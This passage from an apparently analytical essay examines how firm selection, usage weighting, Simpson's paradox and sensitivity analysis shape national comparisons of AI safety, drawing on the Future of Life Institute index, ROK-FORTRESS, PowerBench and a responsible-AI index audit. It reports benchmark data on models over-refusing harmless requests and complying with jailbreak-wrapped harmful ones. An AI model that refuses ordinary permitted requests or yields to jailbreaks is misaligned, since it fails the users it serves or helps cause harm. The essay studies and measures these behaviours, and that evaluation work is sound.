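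If one firm stands for each country, the result therefore depends heavily on which firms are picked. The American firm scores higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairs, but the gap runs from 2.19 points in America's favor (Anthropic against DeepSeek) to 0.23 points in China's (xAI against Z.ai). Using the companies CAISI chose in 2025 (OpenAI and Anthropic for America, DeepSeek for China) gives an American lead of 2.00 points, nearly double the lead with all eight firms.

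### Leaving out one firm at a time

A simple way to see how much a country's mean depends on one firm is to remove each firm in turn and recompute it.

| Firm left out | US mean | China mean | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.78 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Anthropic | 1.57 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI | 1.66 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.73 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Meta | 1.90 | 0.74 | 1.16 |
| xAI | 2.07 | 0.74 | 1.33 |
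| Z.ai | 1.78 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.78 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek | 1.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

xAI moves the American mean the most, by 0.28 points, so it is the clearest outlier firm in the group. The size of the shift follows a simple rule. If a country has n firms, leaving out firm f changes the mean by:

(mean − score of f) / (n − 1)

Leaving out xAI raises the US mean by (1.78 − 0.65) / 4, or about 0.28 points. DeepSeek is only 0.27 points below the Chinese mean, but there are only two other Chinese firms, so leaving it out still raises the mean by about 0.14 points. The institute's decision to keep DeepSeek for another edition therefore lowered the Chinese mean by that amount.

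Removing any one firm leaves the American mean well above the Chinese mean. The American mean is still higher, at 0.99, without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all together. It falls below the Chinese mean only if xAI is the only American firm left.

The same method works for firms missing from the index. A fourth Chinese company with a perfect 4.3 would raise the Chinese mean to 1.63, still below the American one. It would take eight more American companies, all scoring zero, to pull the American mean below China's. If one accepts the scores themselves, almost no realistic change in the list of firms would reverse the American lead on the mean.

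Europe's position is much less secure because Mistral is the only European company scored. A second European company with a score above 1.15, roughly a D+, would lift the European mean above the Chinese one.

One firm can also decide which country leads in a single domain. In Current Harms, where the two countries nearly tie, China moves ahead if either Anthropic or DeepSeek is left out. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the American mean from 1.48 to 1.18, and leaving out DeepSeek raises the Chinese mean from 1.37 to 1.70. Without xAI, the American mean rises to 1.85. Because these means come from letter grades, the two reversals are probable but not certain. They are a good reason not to base a claim about either country on this domain alone.

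### A cutoff that xAI missed by 0.05

The institute's pattern of one failing company per region depends on where the failing line is. A company needs 0.7 for a D-, and xAI scored 0.65. xAI would have passed with another 0.3 points in one of the six domains, which is the difference between a D and a D+.

| Cutoff | US firms below it | Chinese firms below it | European firms below it |
|---|---|---|---|
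| 0.6 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| 0.7 (D-) | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| 1.0 (D) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| 2.0 (C) | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| 2.3 (C+) | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

One firm per region fails only if the cutoff for passing is above 0.65 and no higher than 0.87. With a slightly lower cutoff, no American company fails. If the lowest passing grade were a D, every Chinese company in the index would fail, and a headline could describe unsafe AI as mainly a Chinese and European problem. The pattern is also new, since xAI and DeepSeek both had a D in the winter 2025 edition, and none of the eight companies that appear in both editions failed then.

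Even at 0.7, where each group has one failure, that is a fifth of the American firms, a third of the Chinese firms and the only European firm. The grades support the institute's broader point, that inadequate safety is a global problem, better than the count does, because even the best company got only a C+.

### How surprising the gap would be by chance

With only eight American and Chinese firms, a gap between the two countries could arise by luck, and a permutation test measures how easily. If country had nothing to do with the scores, any five of the eight firms could just as well have been the American ones. There are 56 ways to choose five firms from eight, and the test counts how many give a total at least as high as the real American total of 8.92.

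That is the same as asking when the other three firms total 2.22 or less. It happens in three cases:

- Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek (2.22, the real grouping)
- xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek (2.00)
- xAI, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek (1.99)

The p-value, the share of choices that produce a result at least this extreme, is 3/56, or about 0.054. This is just above 0.05, the threshold researchers often use for statistical significance. A two-sided test, which also counts gaps of this size in China's favor, gives 5/56, or about 0.089.

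xAI is again the reason. Had it scored above 0.88, the three Chinese firms would have been the bottom three, and the p-value would have been 1/56, or 0.018. That is the lowest value that a test with five firms and three firms can give. For Europe the test is hopeless. Mistral came last of nine, and a firm picked at random would do so one time in nine (0.11), so no score could have made its result significant.

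But the usual reading of a p-value assumes a random sample or a random assignment, and the index has neither. Nobody assigned firms to countries at random, and the institute chose them mainly for their capability. What the p-value means therefore depends on the claim:

- If the claim is about these eight firms, there is no sampling to worry about. The American mean is higher, and the remaining doubt is about the grades.
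- If the claim is about all AI developers in each country, the p-value does not cover the main risk, which is that the leading firms differ from the rest. A country's smaller developers could be much less careful than its leaders, and a test on the leaders alone cannot detect that.

The firms are also not independent of each other. The three Chinese companies work under the same regulations, and none has published a safety framework. If the lack of a framework lowered all three scores, the index contains fewer than three separate pieces of evidence about Chinese firms. The reviewers also knew which country each company came from. The Future of Life Institute itself says it is challenging to compare Chinese and American companies fairly because their circumstances differ.

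The p-value of 0.054 is best read as describing how well the two groups separate. They overlap at only one firm, but with so few firms, even one overlap makes chance hard to rule out. A p-value slightly above or below 0.05 does not settle whether the difference is real.

### Four Korean models that do not cluster

A country mean is most useful when the country's firms resemble each other, and South Korea's do not. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), from the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tested 14 models on 1,235 tasks about threats such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. Each task pairs a harmful request, usually wrapped in a jailbreak, with a harmless one on a similar subject. Each model therefore gets a risk score for the harmful content it produces and an over-refusal rate for the harmless requests it declines.

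Four of the models are Korean: Solar Open from Upstage, HyperCLOVA X from Naver, Kanana 2 from Kakao and K-EXAONE from LG. Solar Open had a low risk score, but it refused about 19% of harmless requests, more than any other model in the study. The other three had above-median risk scores and rarely refused harmless requests. Testing only Solar Open would have made Korean AI look overcautious, testing only one of the others would have made it look permissive, and averaging all four would not describe any of them well.

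The models also fall into different groups depending on the measure. In one experiment, the researchers removed the jailbreaks and asked for the harmful content directly. HyperCLOVA X's compliance rate was 15.0 points lower in Korean than in English, and Kanana 2's was 7.1 points lower. Language made almost no difference for K-EXAONE and Solar Open. Another experiment compared requests set in the United States with requests set in Korea. The Korean setting significantly weakened the effect of language for K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, but not for HyperCLOVA X or Solar Open.

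A model can look permissive on one benchmark and cautious on another. HyperCLOVA X was one of the permissive models in Lee and colleagues' study, but they cite a separate Korean benchmark with images, KSAFE-MM, where it had the lowest attack success rate and the highest refusal rate on questions specific to Korea.

The researchers conclude that Korean models consistently strike a good balance between safety and usefulness. Their detailed results don't support this, since three of the four Korean models have above-median risk and the fourth has the worst over-refusal rate. The researchers also warn against reading too much into the Korean models' ranks, because they refined the attacks using American models. These attacks probably work best on American models, so the Korean models may be riskier than their ranks suggest.

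Some of the differences in the study are between open and closed models rather than between countries. When asked directly for harmful content, the closed models, all American, complied less often in Korean than in English, by an average of 4.5 points. The five international open models complied more often in Korean, by an average of 6.0 points. Three of those five are Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3), but one is American (Llama 4) and one is French (Mistral Large 3). Researchers who compared only closed American models with open Chinese ones would have found the same split and could easily have mistaken it for a difference between the two countries.

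## Counting firms by how much their models are used

A country mean that gives every firm the same weight treats a company with hundreds of millions of users like one with hardly any. That suits a question about how a country's developers behave. A question about the AI that people actually use calls for a usage-weighted mean, in which each firm counts in proportion to its use:

S(country) = Σ_f u(f) × s(f) / Σ_f u(f)

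Here u(f) is how much people use firm f's models, and s(f) is the firm's composite score. Suppose a country has two firms, one scoring 80 with 90% of the use and one scoring 40 with the other 10%. The plain mean is 60 and the usage-weighted mean is 76.

When a few firms carry most of the weight, the result rests on less evidence than the list of firms suggests. The effective number of models (or firms) measures how much less:

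N = 1 / Σ_f w(f)²

w(f) is firm f's share of the total use. For five firms with 20% each, N is 5. If one firm has 80% and the other four have 5% each, the squared shares add up to 0.65 and N is about 1.5. The average still covers five firms, but one of them largely decides it.

### Twenty-four models that count as five

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, published enough detail to show what usage weighting does to a comparison between the United States and China. They tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on 576 requests that would shift power between people, along with 192 control requests that shift no power but that a cautious model might still decline. The power-shifting requests come in three equal groups:

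- In self-empowerment, the user gains power and nobody loses any.
- In disempowerment, someone else loses power and the user gains none.
- In power grabbing, the user takes power from someone else.

Refusing more of these requests is not clearly safer, because they involve no harmful or illegal means and some concern ordinary ambitions, such as taking over a colleague's job as managing partner. The results are more useful for showing how weighting works than for deciding which country's models are safer.

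The team found no statistically significant difference in refusal by developer country. The odds of refusal were 2.32 times as high for Chinese models as for American ones (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 5.73, p = 0.067). That interval includes both no difference and a very large one, so the test can't establish whether refusal differs by country.

Some of the team's other analyses weight each model by its share of requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The shares cover August 18 to September 16, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had 40% of the requests, so the 24 models count as 5.3 equally weighted ones. Calculated separately, the 12 American models count as 3.0 and the 12 Chinese models as 6.5.

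Martorell and colleagues do not report usage-weighted refusal rates by country, but their figures for each model are enough to calculate them. The next table combines the three kinds of power-shifting request.

| Weighting | US refusal rate | China refusal rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model equal | 12.1% | 15.4% | 3.3 points |
| By OpenRouter requests | 7.9% | 17.5% | 9.6 points |
| By requests, without GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.2% | 17.5% | 9.3 points |

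Weighting by use nearly triples the gap, and removing Luna hardly changes the result. The American average falls mainly because xAI's Grok 4.3, which refused 35.1% of the requests, had only 1.1% of the traffic. Two Google models that refused 1.0% and 3.1% had almost 17% between them. On the Chinese side, Tencent's Hy3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had nearly half of the traffic, and each refused about 20%.

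The usage-weighted gap is larger but also less certain. If the models are treated as a sample of what each country's developers make, the gap's standard error (its typical error from which models happen to be in the sample) is about 3.0 points with equal weights and roughly 5.6 points with usage weights and the effective numbers above. Neither gap is twice its standard error, so the weighted figures do not settle the question that the unweighted test left open.

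### A result that stayed put while the test changed

The main usage-weighted result in *PowerBench* concerns nationality. The team sent each request in two versions, one with a user on the American side and a target on the Chinese side, and one with the sides swapped. Each side included the country and its allies. An odds ratio below 1 means models refused less often when the target was on the American side.

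The main text uses different statistical methods for its unweighted and weighted odds ratios, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. The ratios are close, at 0.83 unweighted and 0.84 weighted for disempowerment, and 0.88 and 0.90 for power grabbing. An appendix also applies the weighted method with equal weights, which allows a direct comparison.

| Request type | First method, equal weights | Second method, equal weights | Second method, weighted by use | Weighted, without Luna |
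|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Power grabbing | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Under the second method, weighting does strengthen the apparent bias, especially for disempowerment. Most of that change comes from Luna, because the figure returns to 0.90 without it. The direction is the same in every column.

The two methods also support different claims. The first treats the 24 models as a sample, so its uncertainty covers what other models might do. The second keeps the models fixed and repeatedly redraws the prompts at random, so its uncertainty covers only what these models might do with other prompts. For power grabbing, the q-value (a p-value adjusted for the number of tests) falls from 0.093 under the first method to 0.007 under the second with usage weights. The second result is significant only for a narrower claim, about these 24 models in that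 month's traffic, so the drop does not show that weighting by use made the evidence stronger.

The appendix also shows a difference between languages that disappears without Luna. With usage weights, the odds of refusing a disempowerment request were 1.65 times as high in Hindi as in English. Without Luna, they were 1.05 times as high, which is not a detectable difference. The team kept Luna in its main results because traffic was that concentrated. Keeping it makes sense for describing the traffic, but a national average with 54% of its weight on one model is weak evidence about the country's other developers.

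### Requests, tokens, downloads and users

OpenRouter requests are only one way to measure use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models by downloads and by tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. For apps in China, the research firm QuestMobile publishes how many people use each app a month (凤凰网科技, *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜*, 2026) and how often each person opens it (李, *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一*, 2026).

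| Measure | 2026 figures | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| API requests | OpenRouter requests to the 24 *PowerBench* models: US 73.5%, China 26.5% | People who use apps, and companies that buy directly from developers |
| Tokens | Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January: 72.7% | The same groups, and everyone who uses closed models |
| Downloads | Total up to March: China 1.15 billion, US 723 million, Europe 163 million | Users of closed models, and people served by a copy that someone else downloaded |
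| App users | Monthly users in China, first half of the year: Doubao 382 million, Qwen 167 million, DeepSeek 130 million | Users abroad, and developers who build on the models |
| Uses per person | September, in China: Doubao 72.0, DeepSeek 65.9, Qwen under 20 | The same groups as for app users |

The first two rows come from the same service, but a different country leads in each. American models lead on requests because that count includes closed models such as OpenAI's, while the token figures cover only open ones. A model can also rank differently by requests than by tokens, since one request to an agent working through a large program may use far more tokens than a short question.

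Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. A download is any request for a model's files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. An automated software test that fetches the same small model every day adds to the count each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers may count only once. About three quarters of downloads are for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The count also leaves out other sites, such as ModelScope. Even so, Lambert and Brand find that the available measures of use show similar overall trends.

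That agreement doesn't extend to individual firms. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of China's 1.15 billion downloads, or 82%, so weighting Chinese firms by downloads gives an effective number of at most 1.5 firms. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek and Xiaomi led the open models in January, with 31.1% and 27.2% of tokens. Meta's Llama was still second in total downloads in March 2026 but had been absent from OpenRouter's monthly top ten of open models since August 2025. Total downloads include those of models that people may have stopped using.

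ByteDance's weight depends more than any other firm's on how use is measured. Its Seed 2.1 Turbo had 0.0% of the requests in *PowerBench* after rounding, yet its Doubao app has more users in China than Qwen and DeepSeek combined. An average weighted by OpenRouter use would leave out most of the people who use ByteDance's models.

App figures also vary between trackers. *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reports July figures from the firm Xsignal, which put Doubao at 529 million users, 38% more than QuestMobile's figure for the first half of the year. Xsignal's figures for Qwen and DeepSeek were only 6% or 7% higher than QuestMobile's. Its Doubao figure may be so much higher partly because it counts visitors to Doubao's website as well as app users.

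Xsignal also lists Quark, another Alibaba app, at 192 million users. Adding it to Qwen's 177 million would roughly double Alibaba's weight, although some people probably use both. TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) gives 499 million users for all of China's AI-native apps in May, but the three largest apps in the table add up to 679 million. Many people evidently use more than one app, so adding up the apps' users counts them more than once.

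The month in which users are counted can matter as much as the choice of tracker. According to *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen had 72 million users in January, 322 million in February during a Lunar New Year promotion, and between 170 and 190 million afterwards. Weighting an average by February's users instead of January's would have more than quadrupled the user count for Alibaba, although nobody had changed how its models behave.

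Weighting firms by users can also give a different average score from weighting them by uses. Among the Chinese firms that the Future of Life Institute graded, Alibaba scored 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. Alibaba has 56% of the combined users of the Qwen and DeepSeek apps, but DeepSeek has at least 72% of the combined use, calculated by multiplying users by uses per person. The average of the two scores is therefore about 0.70 when weighted by users and at most 0.58 when weighted by uses. The calculation combines user numbers from the first half of the year with usage frequencies from September, and it leaves out Z.ai, which the QuestMobile figures don't include.

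An evaluator also has to decide whose use to count. Domestic figures are suitable for assessing the risks that people in China face from Chinese apps, but assessing Chinese AI's effect on the world requires figures for worldwide use, including use by foreign developers who download the models.

Some records show little of that foreign use. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at similar rates, but US patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude and almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal review and caution about disclosure keep mentions of Chinese models out of patents, so counting those mentions would understate how much American companies use the models.

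### Bounds without usage data

Countries can be compared even without usage data, because a weighted mean lies between the lowest and highest scores whatever the weights. On the institute's overall scores, the American mean must lie between xAI's 0.65 and Anthropic's 2.66, and the Chinese mean between DeepSeek's 0.47 and Z.ai's 0.88. The two ranges overlap slightly, so some weights would put China ahead.

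All of those sets give xAI most of the American use. The share at which the two countries tie is:

xAI share = (R − T) / (R − 0.65)

R is the average score of the rest of American use, and T is the Chinese mean to match. The answer depends on which firms account for the rest of that use.

| Rest of American use | Chinese use | xAI share for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Spread equally over the other four firms | Spread equally (mean 0.74) | 94% |
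| All at Meta | Spread equally (mean 0.74) | 87% |
| All at Meta | All at Z.ai (0.88) | 66% |

The last row combines the assumptions most favorable to China, so it gives the true bound. If xAI has less than about 66% of American use, the American mean is higher whatever the other shares are. Among the American models in *PowerBench*, Grok 4.3 had about 1.5% of the requests. That figure covers only one xAI model and mostly reflects use by developers, but xAI's total share would have to be far larger before the American mean could fall below China's.

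Exact usage data is not needed to tell which country leads if no American firm has more than half of the use. The American mean is then lowest when xAI and Meta each have half, which gives about 0.99. China's highest possible mean is 0.88, so the United States leads under any weights within that limit.

The institute's grades for Current Harms, where the two countries nearly tie, are much less secure. If all Chinese use is at Z.ai and Alibaba, which both got a C-, the Chinese mean is 1.7. If American use is split between Meta, with a D- (0.7), and firms with a C (2.0), the countries tie when Meta has about 23%:

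2.0 − 1.3 × 0.23 ≈ 1.7

If xAI, with its F, took Meta's place, 15% would be enough. These are plausible shares, so usage data could decide this comparison.

But the 23% is uncertain because each letter grade stands for a range of scores. Depending on the exact scores, the share for a tie could be from almost zero to about 46%.

Leaving DeepSeek out also favors China, because DeepSeek got only a D-. If we divide Chinese use between Alibaba and DeepSeek by number of app users, the Chinese mean falls to about 1.26, and Meta would need about 57% of American use for the two countries to tie. If we divide it by number of uses, Meta would need at least 78%. The choice between these two measures of Chinese use therefore changes the American market share Meta needs by more than 20 percentage points.

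These bounds cover only the firms the institute graded, which do not include ByteDance. Its app, Doubao, accounts for about 70% of uses among the three largest Chinese apps. If those apps represent Chinese use as a whole, ByteDance would need an overall score of about 2.3, roughly the same as OpenAI's, for the usage-weighted Chinese mean to match the unweighted American mean of 1.78. No Chinese company in the index scored close to 2.3, but ByteDance might differ, and better usage data would not show how it would score.

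### When the mix of open and closed models decides the result

Weighting by usage can make one country's AI look less safe than another's even if its models are safer in every category. Suppose two countries each have open models and closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

| | Closed models' score | Open models' score | Share of use that is closed | Usage-weighted mean |
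|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 60 | 20% | 66 |
| Country B | 85 | 50 | 80% | 78 |

Country A is ahead by 5 points on closed models and by 10 on open ones, but country B is ahead by 12 overall. Closed models score higher in both countries, and people in country B use them much more. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox.

Leading American labs mostly keep their models closed, while most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, according to Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China. Open models can do much worse on safety tests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a median violation rate of 23.7% for 26 closed models and 72.8% for 46 open ones.

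With those two rates, the mix alone could produce a large national gap. If two countries' models were equally safe within each category, a country with 20% closed use would have a violation rate of about 63%, and one with 80% closed use would have a rate of about 34%. This calculation treats the medians as averages and relies on one unusual test of models controlling a health-care robot, so real gaps may be smaller.

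To compare countries without the effect of their different mixes of open and closed use, an evaluator can standardize the scores by giving both countries the same share of each. Demographers do the same with age when they compare death rates, because a country with more old people can have a higher death rate even if it is healthier at every age.

| Common mix | Country A | Country B | A's lead |
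|---|---|---|---|
| 20% closed (A's own mix) | 66 | 57 | 9 |
| 50% closed | 75 | 67.5 | 7.5 |
| 80% closed (B's own mix) | 84 | 78 | 6 |

Country A leads under any mix applied to both countries because it leads in both categories. With an even mix, its models score 7.5 points higher. B's raw lead is 12 points, so the difference in mix must shift the result by 19.5 points in B's favor. If each country led in one category, the choice of common mix could decide the winner, and the evaluator would need to report the two categories separately.

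Whether to standardize depends on what the comparison is for. The raw figures are better for measuring how safe a typical interaction is, because people in country B get safer models more often. Standardizing makes sense when the question is which country's developers build safer models of each kind.

Even then, standardizing hides whether developers chose to release their models openly, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. A country whose firms release their strongest models openly would get the same mix as a country whose firms keep theirs closed. This is a fair objection if the comparison is meant to take that choice into account.

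Standardizing also requires a separate safety score for each category, and the score for an original open model may not describe the versions people run. Luong counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, or versions modified by other people. Some may be safer than the original and others may have no safeguards left, but applying the score from Alibaba's own release to all of them would hide these differences.

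### Use is not exposure to harm

Weighting by use assumes that harm grows roughly in proportion to use. This assumption is most plausible for everyday problems, such as wrong medical advice or a chatbot that encourages dependence. A fault in Doubao affects far more people than the same fault in a small competitor's app.

Even then, the right unit depends on the harm. According to 李, people opened Doubao more often than DeepSeek in September but spent slightly more time in DeepSeek (136.7 minutes a month against 132.5). The number of times people open an app may be the better measure for bad advice, and minutes may be better for dependence. Neither shows how many users are children or people in a crisis, who may face more risk than the average user.

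Weighting firms by usage can understate the risk of rare, severe misuse, because one capable person with a helpful model could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If one user in ten million wanted to make a biological weapon, a model with 380 million users would have about 38 such users, and a model with 10 million would have one. The smaller model would get about 3% of the weight in an average of the two.

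Attackers would also pick the weakest model, however few people use it. Suppose 99% of a country's use goes to models that stop 99.9% of dangerous requests, and 1% goes to a model that stops none. If attackers used the models in the same proportions as everyone else, about 1.1% of their requests would succeed. If they all switched to the weak model, every request would succeed, though it lowers the country's usage-weighted score by only one point out of 100.

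## Testing whether a ranking survives other reasonable choices

Dropping a firm, reweighting a test or replacing the mean with the median can each change a national comparison. A published ranking depends on all these choices at once, and two changes that matter little separately can together reverse the order of two countries. In *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005) proposed two methods for testing how much a result depends on such choices. In uncertainty analysis, the evaluator recomputes a score under many reasonable combinations of choices to see how widely it varies. Sensitivity analysis shows which choices cause most of that variation.

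### Recomputing the gap

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the choices behind the score, with the options that a reasonable evaluator could defend for each.
2. Pick one option for every choice and recompute the comparison.
3. Repeat this for all the combinations, or for a few thousand random ones if there are too many.
4. Report how far the results spread and how often each country leads.
5. Work out how much of the spread comes from each choice.

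The OECD's handbook suggests varying seven things: the indicators included, the errors in the data, the method for filling in missing values, the normalization, the weighting method, the exact weights, and the rule for combining indicators. A comparison of countries' AI developers also needs to vary the list of firms and the weight of each firm. The number of combinations grows quickly but is often manageable. For example, three normalizations, three sets of weights, two kinds of average and four ways to combine firms give 72 versions, which fit in a spreadsheet.

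Some weighting and averaging methods don't make sense together. Benefit of the doubt, a weighting method in the handbook, sets each country's weights from that country's own data. It works only with additive scores, so an evaluator who also tries the geometric mean has to leave out that pairing.

If the question is which of two countries leads, the number to record for each version is the difference between their scores:

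D = S(US) − S(China)

Recording each country's range separately can hide whether the ranking ever changes. Suppose the American score runs from 50 to 70 across the versions and the Chinese score from 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, but if a more generous normalization raises both scores by the same amount, D could be 5 in every version, with the American score always higher.

In the handbook's main example, the Technology Achievement Index, the order of Finland and the United States depends on how the indicators are combined. The index covers 23 countries and uses eight indicators, such as patents, schooling and electricity use. With equal weights and simple addition, Finland is first and the United States second. The United States moves ahead under the geometric mean, and also under a method that compares countries in pairs and counts the indicators on which each does better. South Korea is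 fifth under addition but sixteenth under the geometric mean, which penalizes its very low figures for royalties and the internet.

### Finding the choices that matter

The first-order sensitivity index measures the effect of one choice on its own:

First(i) = Var( average D for each option of choice i ) / Var(D)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The evaluator takes each option for choice i, averages D over all versions that use it, and calculates the variance of those averages. A value of 0.6 means that if everyone agreed on choice i, the variance of D would fall by 60% on average.

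The total sensitivity index also includes the effects that a choice has only in combination with others, which statisticians call interactions:

Total(i) = average of Var( D with all the other choices fixed ) / Var(D)

Here the evaluator fixes every other choice, lets choice i vary, and averages the resulting variance over all the settings of the other choices.

An invented case shows why both indices are useful. An evaluator tries two sets of tests, A and B, and two firm rules, the mean and the worst firm. The United States leads by 10 points when set A is combined with the mean or set B with the worst firm, and China leads by 10 in the other two combinations. D averages zero for each set of tests and for each firm rule, so both first-order indices are 0. But changing either choice alone always reverses the lead, so both total indices are 1. An evaluator who looked only at first-order indices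 would conclude that neither choice mattered.

### An indicator's weight is not its influence

The same mathematics can show how much each indicator influences a finished score. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) keep the evaluator's choices fixed and estimate how much the variance in overall scores across countries or universities would fall, on average, if one indicator were held constant. This reduction often differs greatly from the indicator's stated weight.

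Their first example is a dean who averages three indicators of professors' work with equal weights: publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the average, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for these two, which does not fit its own formula.)

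Even if the dean rescales the three indicators to have the same variance, correlations can still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, holding either one constant would cut the overall score's variance by 66%, while holding publications constant would cut it by only 23%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two correlated indicators share much of their influence.

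Real indices have the same problem. A version of the Sustainable Society Index gave two of its five groups of indicators, "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", a weight of two sevenths each. Holding the resources group constant would have cut the variance of the overall scores by 67%, compared with 9% for the sustainable world group. Paruolo and colleagues attribute this difference to strong negative correlations among the groups.

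Changing the weights often cannot fix the mismatch. For five indices, the researchers calculated the weights that would give each indicator or group its intended influence. In four of the five, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a country would lose points for doing better.

An indicator can affect the gap between two countries only if they score differently on it. The Future of Life Institute weights its six domains equally, but the domains contribute unequally to the American lead of 1.04 points over China. Risk Assessment accounts for between 17% and 34% of that lead, while Current Harms, which covers harm to users, accounts for between -3% and 8%. These are ranges because the institute publishes domain results only as letter grades.

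### An audit of 47 versions

The Global Index on Responsible AI has one of the more detailed published audits of this kind. It scores governments and national conditions, not AI firms (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), so its ranking doesn't directly measure how American or Chinese models behave. The 2026 edition covers 135 countries, with survey evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Its audit shows how to test a ranking, and how much depends on which tests the evaluators report.

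The index has three pillars. AI Policy, which covers laws, strategies and government programs, has 60% of the weight. Enabling conditions, such as the rule of law and cybersecurity, have 30%, and civil society engagement has 10%. The weights come from the first edition, when the core team divided 100 points among the pillars. The team gives civil society a low weight partly because its data are harder to compare across countries.

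The auditors computed 47 versions of the ranking.

| Type of version | Number |
|---|---|
| Five linear normalizations, three sets of weights, arithmetic mean | 15 |
| The same with the geometric mean | 15 |
| Two non-linear normalizations, three sets of weights, both means | 12 |
| Rankings built from countries' ranks on each indicator | 4 |
| Comparison of countries in pairs, pillar by pillar | 1 |

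The linear normalizations include min-max scaling and z-scores, and the non-linear ones include percentile ranks. The three sets of weights are the published weights, equal weights, and random weights within a set range.

For each country, the team reports an interval of ranks next to the published rank.

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6 to 11 |
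| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26 to 49 |

The American and Chinese intervals do not overlap. They come from the 15 versions with linear normalization and the arithmetic mean, after the auditors dropped each country's best and worst rank. The United States therefore ranked worse than 33rd in at most one version, and China ranked better than 40th in at most one, so the United States was ahead in at least 13 of the 15. Its lead over Ukraine is less certain because their intervals overlap, even though Ukraine's published rank is 17 places lower.

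China's published rank is two places from the top of its interval and 30 from the bottom, so other reasonable choices could lower its rank much more than they could raise it. The weights are probably the reason, because the auditors found that changing the normalization had little effect on ranks. Equal weights would cut the AI Policy pillar from 60% to 33% and raise civil society engagement from 10% to 33%. China probably scores much higher on government policy than on civil society engagement, in which case the heavy weight on policy keeps it near 42nd place.

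### The versions that the intervals leave out

The published intervals omit 32 of the 47 versions, including the ones that changed the ranking most. The choice of normalization affected the ranking least, and the choice of weights affected it more. Pairwise comparison and the geometric mean moved countries furthest from their published ranks, especially when the geometric mean was combined with equal weights.

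Adeleke and colleagues give several reasons for the omission. Rankings built from indicator ranks ignore the index's structure, and methods that count only wins and losses discard the size of the differences between countries. The geometric mean is very sensitive to zeros, which are common because many governments have only begun to make policy on responsible AI. They also consider the 15 linear versions easier to interpret and closer to the index's own method.

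The argument about structure is good, because a version of the index that ignores the distinction between laws and background conditions measures something different. Anyone who accepts the index's design can leave that version out of the test.

The argument about the geometric mean is weaker, because people can reasonably disagree about whether strong laws make up for an absent civil society. In an invented example, one country scores 80 on policy, 0 on civil society and 50 on enabling conditions, and another scores 60 on all three. With the published weights and the arithmetic mean, the uneven country leads by 63 to 60. To soften the effect of zeros, the auditors add 50 to each pillar score before taking the geometric mean and subtract 50 afterwards. Even with that adjustment, the uneven country falls to 59, behind the balanced country's 60.

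An interval based only on arithmetic means could not reveal that reversal. The published intervals show only how much a country's rank varies if one accepts arithmetic averaging. They do not show whether the United States also leads China in the other 32 versions. Other researchers can check this with the team's published data and scoring scripts.

The audit also keeps the penalty for unacceptable uses of AI the same size in all 47 versions, and that choice could affect this comparison. A government loses 4% of its score for one documented case of a use the index treats as unacceptable, such as social scoring or biometric surveillance, and 10% for four or more. The team acknowledges that such cases are harder to document where civil society is weak or information is restricted, so a secretive government may escape a penalty that an open one receives.

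### The most influential indicator

The auditors also removed one indicator at a time. Removing the share of electricity that a country generates from low-carbon sources had the largest effect, changing countries' ranks by a combined 34 places, compared with 30 for cultural and linguistic diversity and 24 for access to redress. Even the largest effect is small, averaging about a quarter of a place per country across 135 countries.

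Still, it is odd for an energy statistic to move a ranking of AI governance more than any law does. This is probably because low-carbon energy shares its group with only one other indicator, the rule of law, and the two have a correlation of just 0.14. When the auditors remove low-carbon energy, its weight passes to the rule of law, which orders countries very differently. The size of that weight does not explain the effect, since low-carbon energy has about 3% of the total weight (half of one dimension's share of the 30% for enabling conditions), while cultural and linguistic diversity has about 4%.

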